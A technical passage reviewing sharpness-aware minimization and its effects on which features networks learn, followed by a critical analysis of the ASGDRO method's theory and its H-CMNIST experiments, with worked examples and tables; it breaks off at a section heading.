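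The network processes the two features separately. It turns the linear feature into a number Φ_easy and the spiral into a number Φ_hard, and its output is

v_easy · Φ_easy + v_hard · Φ_hard

This design let Springer and colleagues measure how well the network learned each feature. They used a simplified method, LSAM, whose uphill step changes only the two last-layer weights, v_easy and v_hard. The downhill step still updates the whole network. LSAM and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) both predicted the label perfectly, but SGD learned the spiral poorly. With LSAM, the error in predicting the label from the spiral alone fell as ρ increased.

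The reason lies in the gradient for the rest of the network. Apart from its sign, the gradient from one example is the product of two factors:

1 / (1 + eᵐ) and v_easy∇Φ_easy + v_hard∇Φ_hard

The first factor is the probability of the wrong label, and it sets how much influence the example has. It shrinks as the margin m grows, which causes gradient starvation. In the second factor, v_easy and v_hard act like separate step sizes for the two features. LSAM's uphill step reduces the last-layer weight of whichever feature contributes most to the right answer, which affects both factors.

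For a numerical example, suppose both last-layer weights are 1, and the easy and hard features contribute 3 and 0.5 to the margin of a single training example. With ρ = 0.5, the calculation gives:

| | SGD | LSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Margin used for the gradient | 3.5 | 1.98 |
| Influence of the example | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| Last-layer weight, easy feature | 1 | 0.51 |
| Last-layer weight, hard feature | 1 | 0.92 |
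| Influence × weight, easy feature | 0.029 | 0.062 |
| Influence × weight, hard feature | 0.029 | 0.111 |

The signal for learning the hard feature is nearly four times as strong as under SGD, while the signal for the easy feature is only twice as strong.

The influence of different examples also becomes more even. A second example with a margin of 1, half from each feature, has an influence of 0.269 under SGD, nine times that of the first example. If LSAM perturbs the weights for each example separately, the second example's influence rises to 0.344, less than three times the first example's influence under LSAM. The network can therefore still learn about the hard feature from an example that the easy feature already classifies well.

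Springer and colleagues then tested whether these two effects cause the improvement. They trained the network with SGD but altered the gradient to include only the more even weighting, only the different step sizes, or both. Each change alone reduced the error on the spiral by a similar amount, and the two together matched LSAM.

Only part of this could be checked in real networks. With ordinary SAM on CelebA and Waterbirds, the uphill step made the examples' influence more even and increased the influence of examples that the harder feature fitted poorly. The step sizes could not be checked, because SAM changes every layer and nobody knows how each layer represents each feature.

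### What the probes measured

Springer and colleagues also compared SAM with SGD on four image datasets that each have two labelled features. They call the feature with the higher error under SGD the harder one. They trained a linear probe (a new last layer) to predict each feature, using data in which the two were unrelated, as in the digit-and-photograph test described earlier. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the probe's error, in per cent, over four runs with different random seeds.

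| Dataset | Easier feature: SGD | Easier feature: SAM | Harder feature: SGD | Harder feature: SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 0.5 | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 15.1 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 ± 2.3 | 7.8 ± 0.5 | 21.8 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 2.0 |
| Digit and photograph | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 12.7 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.5 |
| Digit and clothing | 5.8 ± 4.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 11.6 ± 1.9 | 10.5 ± 0.4 |

The gain on CelebA's harder feature is much larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the gain of 2.1 points is about equal to the standard deviation of the SAM runs, so four runs are too few to be confident in it. The gain on the clothing images is smaller than the variation between the SGD runs.

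The harder feature is sometimes spurious, as with the background in Waterbirds and the person's sex in CelebA. SAM's lower error on these features means that the encoder kept more information about them. The encoder also kept more information about bird type, the invariant feature in Waterbirds, whose error fell from 11.7 to 7.8 per cent. SAM's update does not distinguish spurious from invariant features, so SAM would need another method, such as group DRO, to discourage use of the background.

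A probe shows that information about a feature is present in the encoder's output, but not that the original classifier uses it. A classifier that gives the beak no weight would still do no better than guessing whenever the feet were hidden, however well a probe recovered the beak. Springer and colleagues say that they measure what the representation contains, regardless of how much the final classifier relies on it.

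Better probe results are useful to someone who can retrain the last layer, but retraining requires labelled data in which the features vary separately or some are missing. The same limitation applies to their tests on three collections of images in different styles, such as photographs and cartoons. They trained an encoder on all but one style, then fitted a new last layer on labelled images in the remaining style. SAM improved accuracy by up to 2.9 points, but ordinary domain generalisation provides no labels for the remaining style.

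### Evidence against the flatness explanation

Other work casts doubt on whether SAM gives networks richer representations. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that SAM reduces the rank of a network's features, roughly the number of independent directions in which the encoder's output varies. Moon, Si and Yun (2026) describe the mechanism in *Minor First, Major Last* as systematic pruning of activations, the outputs of a network's units.

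The rank of a representation is not the number of features, such as feet and beaks, that it encodes, so this result need not contradict Springer and colleagues, although it seems to. Suppose the feet and beak each have the value +1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 when hidden. An encoder that outputs only their sum has rank one, and the sum still has the right sign when either feature is hidden. An encoder that outputs the two values separately has a higher rank on images where they differ, but its classifier might ignore the beak. SAM could also reduce the rank by removing directions that carry only noise. The low-rank result therefore doesn't show that SAM discards useful features, though it does rule out the simple view that flatter minima have more varied representations.

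The link between flatness and generalisation is also disputed. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of adaptive sharpness on image and language models, some trained from scratch and some fine-tuned. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It depended more on training settings such as the learning rate, which were associated with better or worse generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, the sharper minima had lower error on data from a different distribution.

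That conflicts with the strong correlation in Kwon and colleagues' tests, probably because the later study covered a wider range of models, including large pretrained ones. A correlation across a few settings of one training procedure may not hold elsewhere. Adaptive sharpness removes the rescaling defect but is still not a reliable predictor.

### Weaker features first

Moon and colleagues prove results about which features SAM learns first in linear diagonal networks, which multiply each input by one weight per layer and add up the products. With two layers, the coefficient of input j is the product of its two weights. Depth changes how the coefficients develop during training, even though the output is always a linear function of the inputs.

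With only one layer, SAM and gradient descent end with the same classifier, up to scale, for almost every linearly separable dataset, whatever the radius ρ and the starting weights.

With two layers, the final result is still the same under certain conditions. If the loss goes to zero and the relative sizes of the coefficients settle, SAM approaches the same solution as gradient descent, which tends to concentrate on few features. The difference is in how it gets there. Moon and colleagues analyse training on a single example whose features have different strengths, meaning different numerical values μⱼ. If all the weights start equal, the coefficient of feature j grows at the relative rate

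2μⱼ · (1 − ρμⱼ / n)

where n increases with the size of the current weights. Under gradient descent, ρ is zero and the strongest feature always grows fastest. SAM's correction is larger for stronger features, so it holds them back while the weights are small.

Take two features with strengths 1 and 2 and let ρ = 1. The growth rates are then:

| Size of the weights, n | Weaker feature | Stronger feature |
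|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gradient descent, any n | 2 | 4 |

The weaker feature grows faster whenever n is below 3. If the initial weights are very small, they all shrink towards zero and the network never learns the task. If they are large, the strongest feature has the largest coefficient throughout. At intermediate sizes, the network relies first on weaker features and later on stronger ones. In a simulation with five features, each one in turn had the largest coefficient, from the weakest to the strongest. Moon and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how far a weaker feature's coefficient can exceed that of the strongest, and in their calculations it was often more than ten times as large.

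The preference for weaker features can be permanent in a less common version of SAM, whose uphill step changes every parameter by exactly ρ. With three layers, the winner is the feature with the largest μⱼ · (αⱼ − ρ) among those with αⱼ above ρ, where μⱼ is the feature's strength and αⱼ is its starting weight in each layer. Suppose ρ = 1, the weaker feature has strength 1 and starting weight 3.5, and the stronger has strength 2 and starting weight 2. The weaker feature wins under SAM, by 2.5 to 2, but the stronger wins under gradient descent, by 4 to 3.5. With two layers, the stronger feature would win under both methods.

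The detailed proofs about training order cover one example and infinitely small steps. Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with several examples, ordinary step sizes and deeper networks. They also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits. Heat maps of the pixels behind its predictions showed that SAM emphasised faint and background pixels more than gradient descent did. Background pixels usually carry little information about the digit, so putting more weight on weak inputs does not always help.

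A weak feature here has a smaller numerical value but does not need a more complicated decision boundary, so it also differs from a hard feature in Shah and colleagues' sense. Moon and colleagues' theorem therefore supports the claim that SAM can counteract the dominance of one feature early in training. It does not show that SAM finds features a network could not otherwise learn, or that a network fully trained with SAM uses more features.

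### Flatness or the training path?

If flatness itself favoured the use of more features, solutions that use several would be flatter. A short calculation, which none of these papers contains, tests this in the two-layer diagonal network. It again uses one example with features of strengths μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 2, but the loss is now squared loss with a target of 1, so that the minima are at finite weights. Each input has the same weight in both layers. If feature j contributes cⱼ to the output and the contributions add up to 1, the curvature in the steepest direction is 2Σcⱼμⱼ. When changes to the parameters are measured relative to each parameter's size, as in ASAM, it is 2Σcⱼ².

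| Features used | Curvature (SAM) | Relative curvature (ASAM) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger only | 4 | 2 |
| Weaker only | 2 | 2 |
| Both equally | 3 | 1 |

The flattest solution by SAM's measure uses only the weaker feature, so it still depends on a single feature. The flattest solution by ASAM's measure uses both features equally. This is an argument for ASAM, but it assumes the network has separate weights for each feature. A deep network may use the same weights to compute several features, and then the formula does not apply.

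The evidence suggests that SAM affects which features a network uses through the path training takes, rather than the flatness of the minimum it reaches. Springer and colleagues reproduced LSAM's benefit by reweighting examples and changing step sizes, with no uphill step and no search for flat minima, though those runs may have ended in flatter minima anyway. In Moon and colleagues' two-layer network, SAM and gradient descent can approach the same solution but rely on different features along the way, so the flatness of that solution cannot explain the difference.

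The effect of batch size also fits the idea that SAM and LSAM work by changing the influence of individual examples. Foret and colleagues found that SAM generalised better when it computed the uphill step separately for smaller sets of examples, although their theorem concerns the loss on the whole training set. In Springer and colleagues' spiral task, LSAM helped less when the batches were very large. An uphill step computed from a large batch fits each example less closely, so an effect that depends on individual examples would plausibly weaken as batches grow.

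The evidence for the path explanation is also incomplete, since the only direct causal test used an artificial task and a network designed to keep the two features apart. A stronger test would train networks with SAM, ASAM, SWAD and SGD, measure how flat their minima are, and then hide one feature at a time without retraining the classifiers. If SWAD's minima were as flat as SAM's but its networks failed more often when a feature was hidden, flatness could not be the cause of the difference.

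## How does ASGDRO combine flat minima with group DRO, and does its theory hold?

Kim and colleagues propose adaptive sharpness-aware group distributionally robust optimisation (ASGDRO) as a training method for sufficient invariant learning. It combines ASAM's uphill step with group DRO's weighting of environments. Group DRO minimises the worst environment's loss at the current parameters, whereas ASGDRO minimises the highest loss that any environment reaches within a small distance of those parameters.

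### The objective and the algorithm

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and Rₑ(θ) for its risk in environment e. ASGDRO looks for the θ that minimises

maxₑ max Rₑ(θ + εₑ), over all εₑ with ‖εₑ‖ ≤ ρ

Each environment has its own εₑ, so the most damaging change for one hospital can differ from the most damaging change for another.

Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.01 in environments A and B. Within the radius ρ, the first model's loss rises to 0.02 in A and 0.30 in B, and the second model's rises to 0.05 in A and 0.06 in B. Group DRO scores both models at 0.01. ASGDRO scores them at 0.30 and 0.06, so it selects the second, whose loss is fairly flat in both environments. Kim and colleagues call such a solution a common flat minimum.

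The algorithm gives each environment a weight qₑ, as group DRO does, and the weights start equal. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. For one environment, compute the loss Rₑ(θ) and its gradient.
2. Compute the uphill step εₑ = ρ · T²∇Rₑ(θ) / ‖T∇Rₑ(θ)‖.
3. Move to θ + εₑ and compute the environment's loss there.
4. Multiply qₑ by exp(γ · Rₑ(θ + εₑ)), where γ is a step size.
5. Return to θ and repeat steps 1 to 4 for the next environment.
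6. After the last environment, divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
7. Compute the weighted gradient Σₑ qₑ∇Rₑ(θ + εₑ).
8. Apply it to the original parameters: θ ← θ − η · Σₑ qₑ∇Rₑ(θ + εₑ), where η is the learning rate.

T contains ASAM's scaling factors. The factor for most parameters is the parameter's absolute value. Each weight in a convolution kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, instead uses the Euclidean norm of the whole kernel.

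The environment weights change slowly. On Waterbirds and similar datasets, Kim and colleagues tried γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. With γ = 0.1, if two environments have losses of 0.30 and 0.02 after the uphill step, one round raises the ratio between their weights by about 3 per cent, and 100 such rounds would raise it 16-fold.

### The hypothesis behind the radius

The motivation for the objective comes from model merging, which combines trained networks by averaging their parameters. Researchers in that field often assume that a model good at several tasks lies between models that are each good at one. Kim and colleagues treat each invariant feature as a task. Let θ₁ be a network that uses only the feet, θ₂ one that uses only the beak and θ₃ one that uses only the tail. They hypothesize that some weighted average of these networks is θ_SI, the network they want, which uses all three features.

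Nobody has θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ in practice, so Kim and colleagues need further assumptions to turn the hypothesis into an objective. They expect all four networks to have about the same training risk, since each feature is enough on its own. They also assume that the risk stays low along the straight line from θ_SI to each of the others, because Neyshabur and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network lie in one basin of low loss. If ρ is the distance from θ_SI to the farthest single-feature network, a ball of radius ρ around θ_SI contains all three. Kim and colleagues conclude that the risk should be low throughout this ball.

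The conclusion does not follow, because low loss along a few straight lines does not guarantee low loss throughout a ball. A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows this. It uses three features that each equal 1, a target of 1, and a linear model that outputs the weighted sum of the features. The single-feature solutions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the even mixture is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The weights add up to 1 everywhere on the lines between these points, so the loss there is zero and both assumptions hold exactly. Each single-feature solution is 0.82 away from the mixture. Raising all three of the mixture's weights by 0.47 moves the same distance, but the output becomes 2.41 instead of 1. Half the squared error is then 1.0, twice the loss from predicting zero.

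The evidence about basins is also indirect. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same task may all rely on the same easy feature. If so, their closeness is weak evidence about networks that rely on different features. Kim and colleagues do not measure how far apart single-feature networks are. On Waterbirds and similar datasets, they try seven values of ρ between 0.05 and 1.5 and keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

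Even if θ_SI did lie at the centre of a flat region, a network that uses only the feet might lie at the centre of another. The objective can favour θ_SI only if using more features makes the region flatter.

### A gradient penalty for each environment

Proposition 1 in Kim and colleagues' paper connects the objective to flatness. It starts by separating the current risk from the largest rise in risk within the radius:

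maxₑ [Rₑ(θ) + max (Rₑ(θ + εₑ) − Rₑ(θ))]

By SAM's first-order approximation, the largest rise is about ρ‖∇Rₑ(θ)‖, so the objective is approximately

maxₑ [Rₑ(θ) + ρ‖∇Rₑ(θ)‖]

ASGDRO adds a penalty on the length of each environment's gradient. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a penalty led to flat minima, and they infer that ASGDRO finds minima that are flat in every environment.

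The approximation is correct, but the gradient is zero at an exact minimum, however sharp the minimum is. The losses ½ · 100 · θ² and ½ · θ² therefore both have zero penalty at θ = 0, even though moving a distance of 0.1 raises the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.005. The penalty can still have an effect because training with small batches keeps the parameters moving around the minimum. At a distance of 0.01, the gradients are 1 and 0.01, so the penalty is a hundred times as large for the sharper loss.

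Other work on SAM points to the same weakness. According to *Flatness Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2023), SAM's first-order approximation somewhat weakens its penalty. The paper combines SAM's flatness measure with a direct gradient penalty so that each reinforces the other. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, even for convex losses, which are usually the easiest to analyse.

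The maximum over environments weakens the claim about common flatness too. Suppose environment A has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.1, while B has a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of length 3. With ρ = 0.05, A contributes 0.505 and B contributes 0.25. The objective is 0.505, and making B flatter would not lower it. ASGDRO's objective restrains sharpness in an environment only when the loss and the penalty together bring that environment level with the worst one. (The algorithm changes its weights gradually, so B would keep some influence for a while.)

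Kim and colleagues use the same toy loss surfaces to criticise group DRO and to illustrate ASGDRO's objective. Each environment's loss is an upside-down bell curve over two parameters, with its lowest point at (−2, 0) for the first environment and (2, 0) for the second. In one version both curves are wide, and in the other the second environment's curve is narrow in one direction. (The printed settings make it narrow along the second parameter, but the text describes it as narrow along the first.) Kim and colleagues' 2022 preprint gives the radius as 0.6.

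Kim and colleagues state that group DRO's lowest worst-environment loss is the same in both versions of their example. The printed settings instead give 0.068 with two wide curves and 0.089 when one is narrow, because the narrow curve is also deeper. ASGDRO's objective, with the exact maximum over the ball, rises from 0.082 to 0.57, so it is far more sensitive to steepness, as they claim. But the two curves have their lowest points in different places, so no parameter setting has zero loss in both environments. The example therefore does not reproduce the original problem, in which several mechanisms fit every environment equally well.

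### Does Theorem 1 hold?

A model in a flat region common to all environments does not necessarily use several features. Theorem 1 is meant to connect the two. It concerns a linear model with p invariant features that all equal 1 and no spurious features. A classifier that uses only feature i gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0. Kim and colleagues mix these classifiers in non-negative proportions λ₁, …, λ_p that add up to 1. The mixture gives feature i a weight of λᵢ, and its output is 1 whatever the proportions are. According to the theorem, ASGDRO's objective is lowest when every λᵢ equals 1/p, so that the classifier uses all the features equally.

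The theorem uses the ordinary radius ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, as plain SAM does. The exact value of the objective is easy to work out, though Kim and colleagues do not do so. Let r be the residual, meaning the output minus the target, and let the loss be ½r². Changing the weights by ε changes the residual by ε₁ + … + ε_p. With a total length of ρ, this sum can be at most ρ√p, which it reaches when all the changes are equal. The worst loss is therefore

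½(|r| + ρ√p)²

This formula does not contain λ. A classifier that uses one feature is exactly as flat as one that uses all of them, so the theorem is false with the ordinary radius.

ASAM's scaling changes the result. Each εᵢ is now λᵢ times a relative change δᵢ, and it is the δᵢ that must have a total length of at most ρ. The residual changes by λ₁δ₁ + … + λ_pδ_p, which is at most ρ‖λ‖, so the worst loss is

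½(|r| + ρ‖λ‖)²

If the λᵢ must add up to 1, ‖λ‖ is smallest when they are all equal. For p = 3, ρ = 0.5 and r = 0, the two formulas give:

| Proportions λ | Worst loss, plain SAM | Worst loss, ASAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.083 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.375 | 0.042 |

The adaptive scaling is therefore essential to the result. Kim and colleagues introduce it for another reason, as a way to strengthen the correlation between flatness and generalisation. In the proof it appears unannounced, when ∇R turns into λ⊙∇R, the product of each λᵢ with the matching entry of the gradient. That step is wrong for the radius in the theorem but right for ASAM, where the size of each weight is λᵢ. (The proof then replaces ‖λ⊙∇R‖ with ‖λ‖ · ‖∇R‖, which is too large by a factor of √p here. This does not affect which λ is best.)

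With ASAM's scaling, the result is more general than the theorem suggests. If the features have different values, the worst loss is ½(|r| + ρ‖c‖)², where c lists each feature's contribution to the output (its value times its weight). For a given total contribution, this loss is lowest when the contributions are equal, so a feature with a small numerical value would contribute as much as one with a large value.

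The proof also relies on the first-order approximation from Proposition 1, which fails in the most relevant case. Multiplying out the exact formula gives

½r² + ρ|r| · ‖λ‖ + ½ρ²‖λ‖²

The middle term is the first-order penalty. If the target is 1, every mixture fits it exactly, so r = 0 and this term is zero for every λ. The approximation therefore has the same value for a single-feature classifier and an even mixture. The differences in the table come entirely from the last term, which the approximation leaves out.

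### Does the algorithm reach the even mixture?

A minimum of the objective matters only if training moves towards it, and in the setting of Theorem 1 the algorithm does not. The gradient of the loss is the residual times the input, and the input is (1, 1, …, 1), so every weight has the same gradient, both at θ and at θ + ε. Each update therefore adds the same number to every weight, and the differences between the weights never change.

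For example, if the weights start at (0.9, 0, 0), with a target of 1, ρ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, ASAM's uphill step lowers the first weight to 0.45, which makes the output 0.55 too low. The update then adds 0.055 to each original weight, giving (0.955, 0.055, 0.055). The first weight still exceeds the others by 0.9, and it will after every later update.

SAM drops the term of the exact derivative that would push the weights towards equality. For ½(|r| + ρ‖λ‖)², that term would shrink large weights more than small ones. ASGDRO applies only the gradient at the shifted point, so it lacks this effect. Weight decay would slowly even out the weights, but it would do the same under ordinary training. If all the weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent reaches (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) without any uphill step.

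Deep networks can behave differently because the gradient for one layer depends on the weights in the others. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, the uphill step helped a network learn a harder feature by changing those weights. This mechanism explains more plausibly than Theorem 1 how ASGDRO could learn several features, but it acts during training and would need its own proof for ASGDRO.

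Group DRO also has no effect in the theorem. Every environment has the same features and the same loss, so removing the maximum over environments changes nothing. The theorem is therefore about ASAM alone, and it treats all predictive features alike. If the background had been one of the p features and had agreed with the label on every training image, it would have contributed as much as each of the other features.

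### The argument for removing spurious features

Kim and colleagues deal with spurious features in a separate argument, adapted from the analysis of SAM and low-rank features by Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues. It considers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and follows one unit through one update. Let a be the unit's total input, before ReLU. Let R be the squared loss in the worst environment, f the network's output and x the input. The update has two parts. One has the same direction as ordinary gradient descent but takes a larger step. The other subtracts

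ηρ · (√R / ‖∇f‖) · ‖x‖² · a

from every active unit. Kim and colleagues reason that a high loss in the worst environment is a sign that the most active units encode spurious features. The subtraction then pushes those units below zero, and ReLU switches them off.

The size of this effect depends on the factor in front of a. If the factor is 0.05, the subtraction lowers a from 2 to 1.9, and repeating it would never by itself bring a below zero. The subtraction switches the unit off in one step only if the factor is greater than 1, which requires a large loss, a large input or a large learning rate. Otherwise, the ordinary part of the update must also lower a for the unit to switch off.

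The subtraction also applies to every active unit in proportion to its activity. If one unit responds to water and another to webbed feet, both with a strength of 2, they shrink by the same amount. Only the ordinary part of the update can affect them differently, because it depends on how each unit changes the error. Treating the active units as spurious features is therefore an assumption, and the equation would describe the loss of an invariant feature just as well. The effect also fades as the loss approaches zero, which is when several mechanisms fit the data equally well and the network could end up with any of them.

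A better reason to expect ASGDRO to discourage spurious features is that it keeps group DRO's weights, which already counteract reliance on the background.

### One uphill step for all environments

The algorithm in the paper computes a separate uphill step for each environment, but Kim and colleagues used it only in the toy example. In all their other experiments, they computed a single step from the average loss over the training data, R_S, and evaluated every environment at the same shifted parameters:

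ε* = ρ · T²∇R_S(θ) / ‖T∇R_S(θ)‖

They give computational efficiency as the reason. Each environment still has its own loss and weight, so the method still emphasises the worst environment, but it no longer searches for the change that most increases the loss in each one.

In the 2022 preprint, Kim and colleagues presented the shared step as the method itself and gave a different reason for it. SAM's measure of flatness depends on the size of the loss, and environments can have very different losses under distribution shift. Separate steps might therefore mismeasure how flat each environment's loss is and give that environment too much or too little weight. They argued that a step based on the average loss would be more stable.

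The shared step changes what Proposition 1 guarantees. Leaving out ASAM's scaling, which does not affect the point, the loss of environment e at the shifted parameters is approximately

Rₑ(θ) + ρ‖∇Rₑ(θ)‖ · cos φₑ

where φₑ is the angle between that environment's gradient and the average gradient. The full penalty applies only if the two point the same way. Suppose that one environment supplies 95 per cent of the training data and another 5 per cent, and that their gradients have the same length but are at right angles. The cosine for the smaller environment is 0.05, so the objective registers about a twentieth of its steepness.

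The penalty can even be negative. If two environments of equal size have gradients of 3 and −1 along one parameter, the average gradient is 1. A step that increases the average loss then lowers the second environment's measured loss, so group DRO's update gives that environment less weight than it would have had without the step.

These problems are smaller once a network fits every environment perfectly. If every environment's loss is zero at θ, no loss can fall any further, so a fall in one environment cannot offset a rise in another. A flat average then limits how sharp each environment's loss can be, but the limit is loose for small groups. The smallest Waterbirds group contains 56 of 4,795 training images, so its loss could rise by up to 86 times as much as the average. Sampling the four groups equally would reduce that factor to four.

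Measurements on trained networks give the shared step some support. On Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues found that the steepest curvature in the minority groups was 5,475 with ASAM, 447 with group DRO and 342 with ASGDRO. ASGDRO's solution is the flattest of the three by this measure, though group DRO alone achieves most of the reduction from ASAM. These are ordinary curvatures, so they have the rescaling defect that ASAM corrects.

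### Separate steps for each domain

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show in *DGSAM* that when SAM looks for flatness in the total loss, it can converge to a "fake flat minimum", where the total loss is flat but the losses of individual domains are sharp. They also give counterexamples showing that the ranking of two minima by sharpness can differ between the total loss and the individual losses. They illustrate this with a toy landscape that has two valleys.

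The simplest case has one parameter and two domains, with losses of 1 + 4θ and 1 − 4θ near θ = 0. The average loss is flat at 1, but increasing θ by 0.1 raises the first domain's loss by 0.4, and decreasing it by 0.1 raises the second's by the same amount. With a shared step, ASGDRO would have an average gradient of zero at θ = 0, and so no direction to step in. Its worst-domain loss would be 1, whereas separate steps of 0.1 for each domain would give 1.4.

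Song and colleagues' method takes an uphill step on each domain's loss in turn, computing each domain's gradient at the point the previous step reached. It reuses these gradients for the downhill update, except the first, which it recomputes at the end because it was computed before any uphill step. With S domains, each update takes S + 1 gradient computations, or 11 for ten domains. SAM takes 2S, or 20 for ten domains, because it needs every domain's gradient before and after its uphill step.

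By the same count, separate steps in ASGDRO would also need 2S gradients, since each environment needs one at θ and one at its own shifted point. The shared step needs gradients for the same amount of data, so it does not reduce this total. But it can process all environments together in two large passes instead of 2S small ones, which is usually faster on a graphics processor. Song and colleagues' climb must go through the domains in sequence, so its saving in time may be smaller than its saving in gradients.

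DGSAM does only part of what ASGDRO is meant to do. It aims to reduce sharpness in every domain, without group DRO's emphasis on the worst one, and its update can depend on the order of the domains. It also doesn't address which features a model uses, since a network that relies only on the feet can have a flat loss in every domain.

Some methods keep a single uphill step but change how much each domain contributes to it. *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts* observes that SAM makes different progress in different domains. Its method, DISAM, accounts for the variance of the domain losses when it computes the step, so that the perturbation is not too large for domains with a high loss or too small for well-fitted ones. The 2022 preprint on ASGDRO raises a similar concern about unequal losses. Averaging the losses does not remove the problem, because a domain with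 a high loss often has a large gradient and so dominates the average.

*Navigating the Flatlands*, a 2026 method, criticises using one strategy for all domains because this ignores that some are harder to learn than others. It adds that a perturbation along a single gradient direction can leave a minimum sharp in other directions. Both criticisms apply to ASGDRO's shared step. The second also applies to its separate steps, since they follow only one direction per environment.

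*DASM* (2026), which concerns the detection of messages hidden in voice streams, warns that perturbing the parameters uniformly risks wiping out the useful signals, which are very faint and differ between domains. A bird's tail that is barely visible in most photographs could be a similar case. If a network's use of the tail depends on small, finely adjusted weights, training for flatness with a large radius might make the network stop using it, leaving the network with fewer features. ASAM's relative scaling gives small weights smaller perturbations, which should reduce this risk for ordinary parameters, but ASGDRO scales every weight in a convolution kernel by the length of the whole kernel.

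## Do the experiments show robustness to missing features?

Kim and colleagues tested ASGDRO on more than a dozen datasets. Only one, Heterogeneous ColoredMNIST (H-CMNIST), which they made themselves, is designed to leave an invariant feature out of the test images.

### Digits without their colour

H-CMNIST contains handwritten digits in two classes. Each class has its own shape and its own colour, and every label is correct, so either shape or colour is enough to tell the classes apart. Each image also has a white box at the top left or the bottom right, which serves as the spurious feature. In training, 95 per cent of the images with a top-left box belong to class 0, and 95 per cent of those with a bottom-right box belong to class 1. The test images reverse these proportions, so a rule that used only the box would be right on 95 per cent of the training images and 5 per cent of the test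 images.

The digits have both colour and shape in TestBed 1, but only shape in TestBed 2. Each test bed has a version with the box and a version without it. Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, three times with each method. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and the spread over the three runs.

| Test images | ERM | ASAM | Group DRO | ASGDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
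| Colour and shape, with box | 97.11 ± 3.44 | 98.57 ± 1.21 | 99.95 ± 0.07 | 99.88 ± 0.11 |
| Colour and shape, no box | 98.75 ± 1.19 | 98.12 ± 1.74 | 99.92 ± 0.08 | 99.83 ± 0.12 |
| Shape, with box | 34.64 ± 9.90 | 34.78 ± 8.41 | 57.53 ± 2.11 | 66.62 ± 5.61 |
| Shape alone | 57.41 ± 2.58 | 57.07 ± 1.91 | 61.44 ± 1.03 | 69.17 ± 6.19 |

Group DRO and ASGDRO both score above 99.8 per cent when colour is present, so they would look equally good on an ordinary test. Their scores differ by 7.7 points without colour or box.

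Guessing would give 50 per cent, so none of the methods did well on shape alone. If a network recognised the shape in some images and guessed the rest, a score of 69.2 per cent would mean it recognised 38 per cent of the images. The same calculation gives 23 per cent for group DRO, 15 for ERM and 14 for ASAM.

The digits' shapes are probably not the obstacle. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST, a network trained on grey digits came within 2 points of the highest accuracy that label noise allowed. Training a network on colourless H-CMNIST digits would show how much accuracy is available from shape on that dataset, but Kim and colleagues do not report this experiment.

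If 40 per cent of test images lacked colour and none had a box, Group DRO would score 84.5 per cent overall and ASGDRO 87.6, while a network that had fully learned both colour and shape would score close to 100. ASGDRO also falls well short of sufficient invariant learning as Kim and colleagues define it. Their definition is based on the worst subset of invariant features, and ASGDRO misclassifies 31 per cent of the images from shape alone.

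The results with the box show how much each method still relies on the spurious feature once colour is gone. Suppose a network follows the box in some images, where it is right 5 per cent of the time, and matches its shape-only accuracy on the rest. ERM's score of 34.6 per cent would then mean that it follows the box in 43 per cent of the images, compared with 7 per cent for group DRO and 4 per cent for ASGDRO. Group DRO therefore removes most of the dependence on the box, but its score on shape alone is only 4 points higher than ERM's.

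### How certain is the gain?

Three runs per method are few, and ASGDRO's results vary much more than group DRO's. Kim and colleagues do not say whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the standard error of the 7.7-point difference is

√((6.19² + 1.03²) / 3) ≈ 3.6

A 95 per cent confidence interval that allows for the unequal spreads runs from about −7 to 23 points. If the values are standard errors, the interval is wider.

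The same numbers also give some evidence in ASGDRO's favour. The mean and standard deviation of three runs limit what the lowest and highest scores can be. Within these limits, ASGDRO's worst run scored between 62.0 and 65.6 per cent and group DRO's best between 62.0 and 62.6, so ASGDRO's worst run was about level with group DRO's best or up to a few points better. If the two methods were equally good, all three ASGDRO runs would beat all three group DRO runs only one time in 20. A real gain is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain. With the same gap and spread, about eight runs per method would usually be enough to detect the gain.

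Kim and colleagues also tuned ASGDRO over more settings. For every method, they tried two learning rates and four strengths of weight penalty, giving eight combinations. For ASAM and ASGDRO, they also tried four values of the radius ρ, which brought the total to 32. When results vary this much from run to run, the best of 32 settings tends to look better than the best of eight, even if the radius has no effect. They do not say which data they used to choose among the settings on H-CMNIST.

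### Which part of ASGDRO helps?

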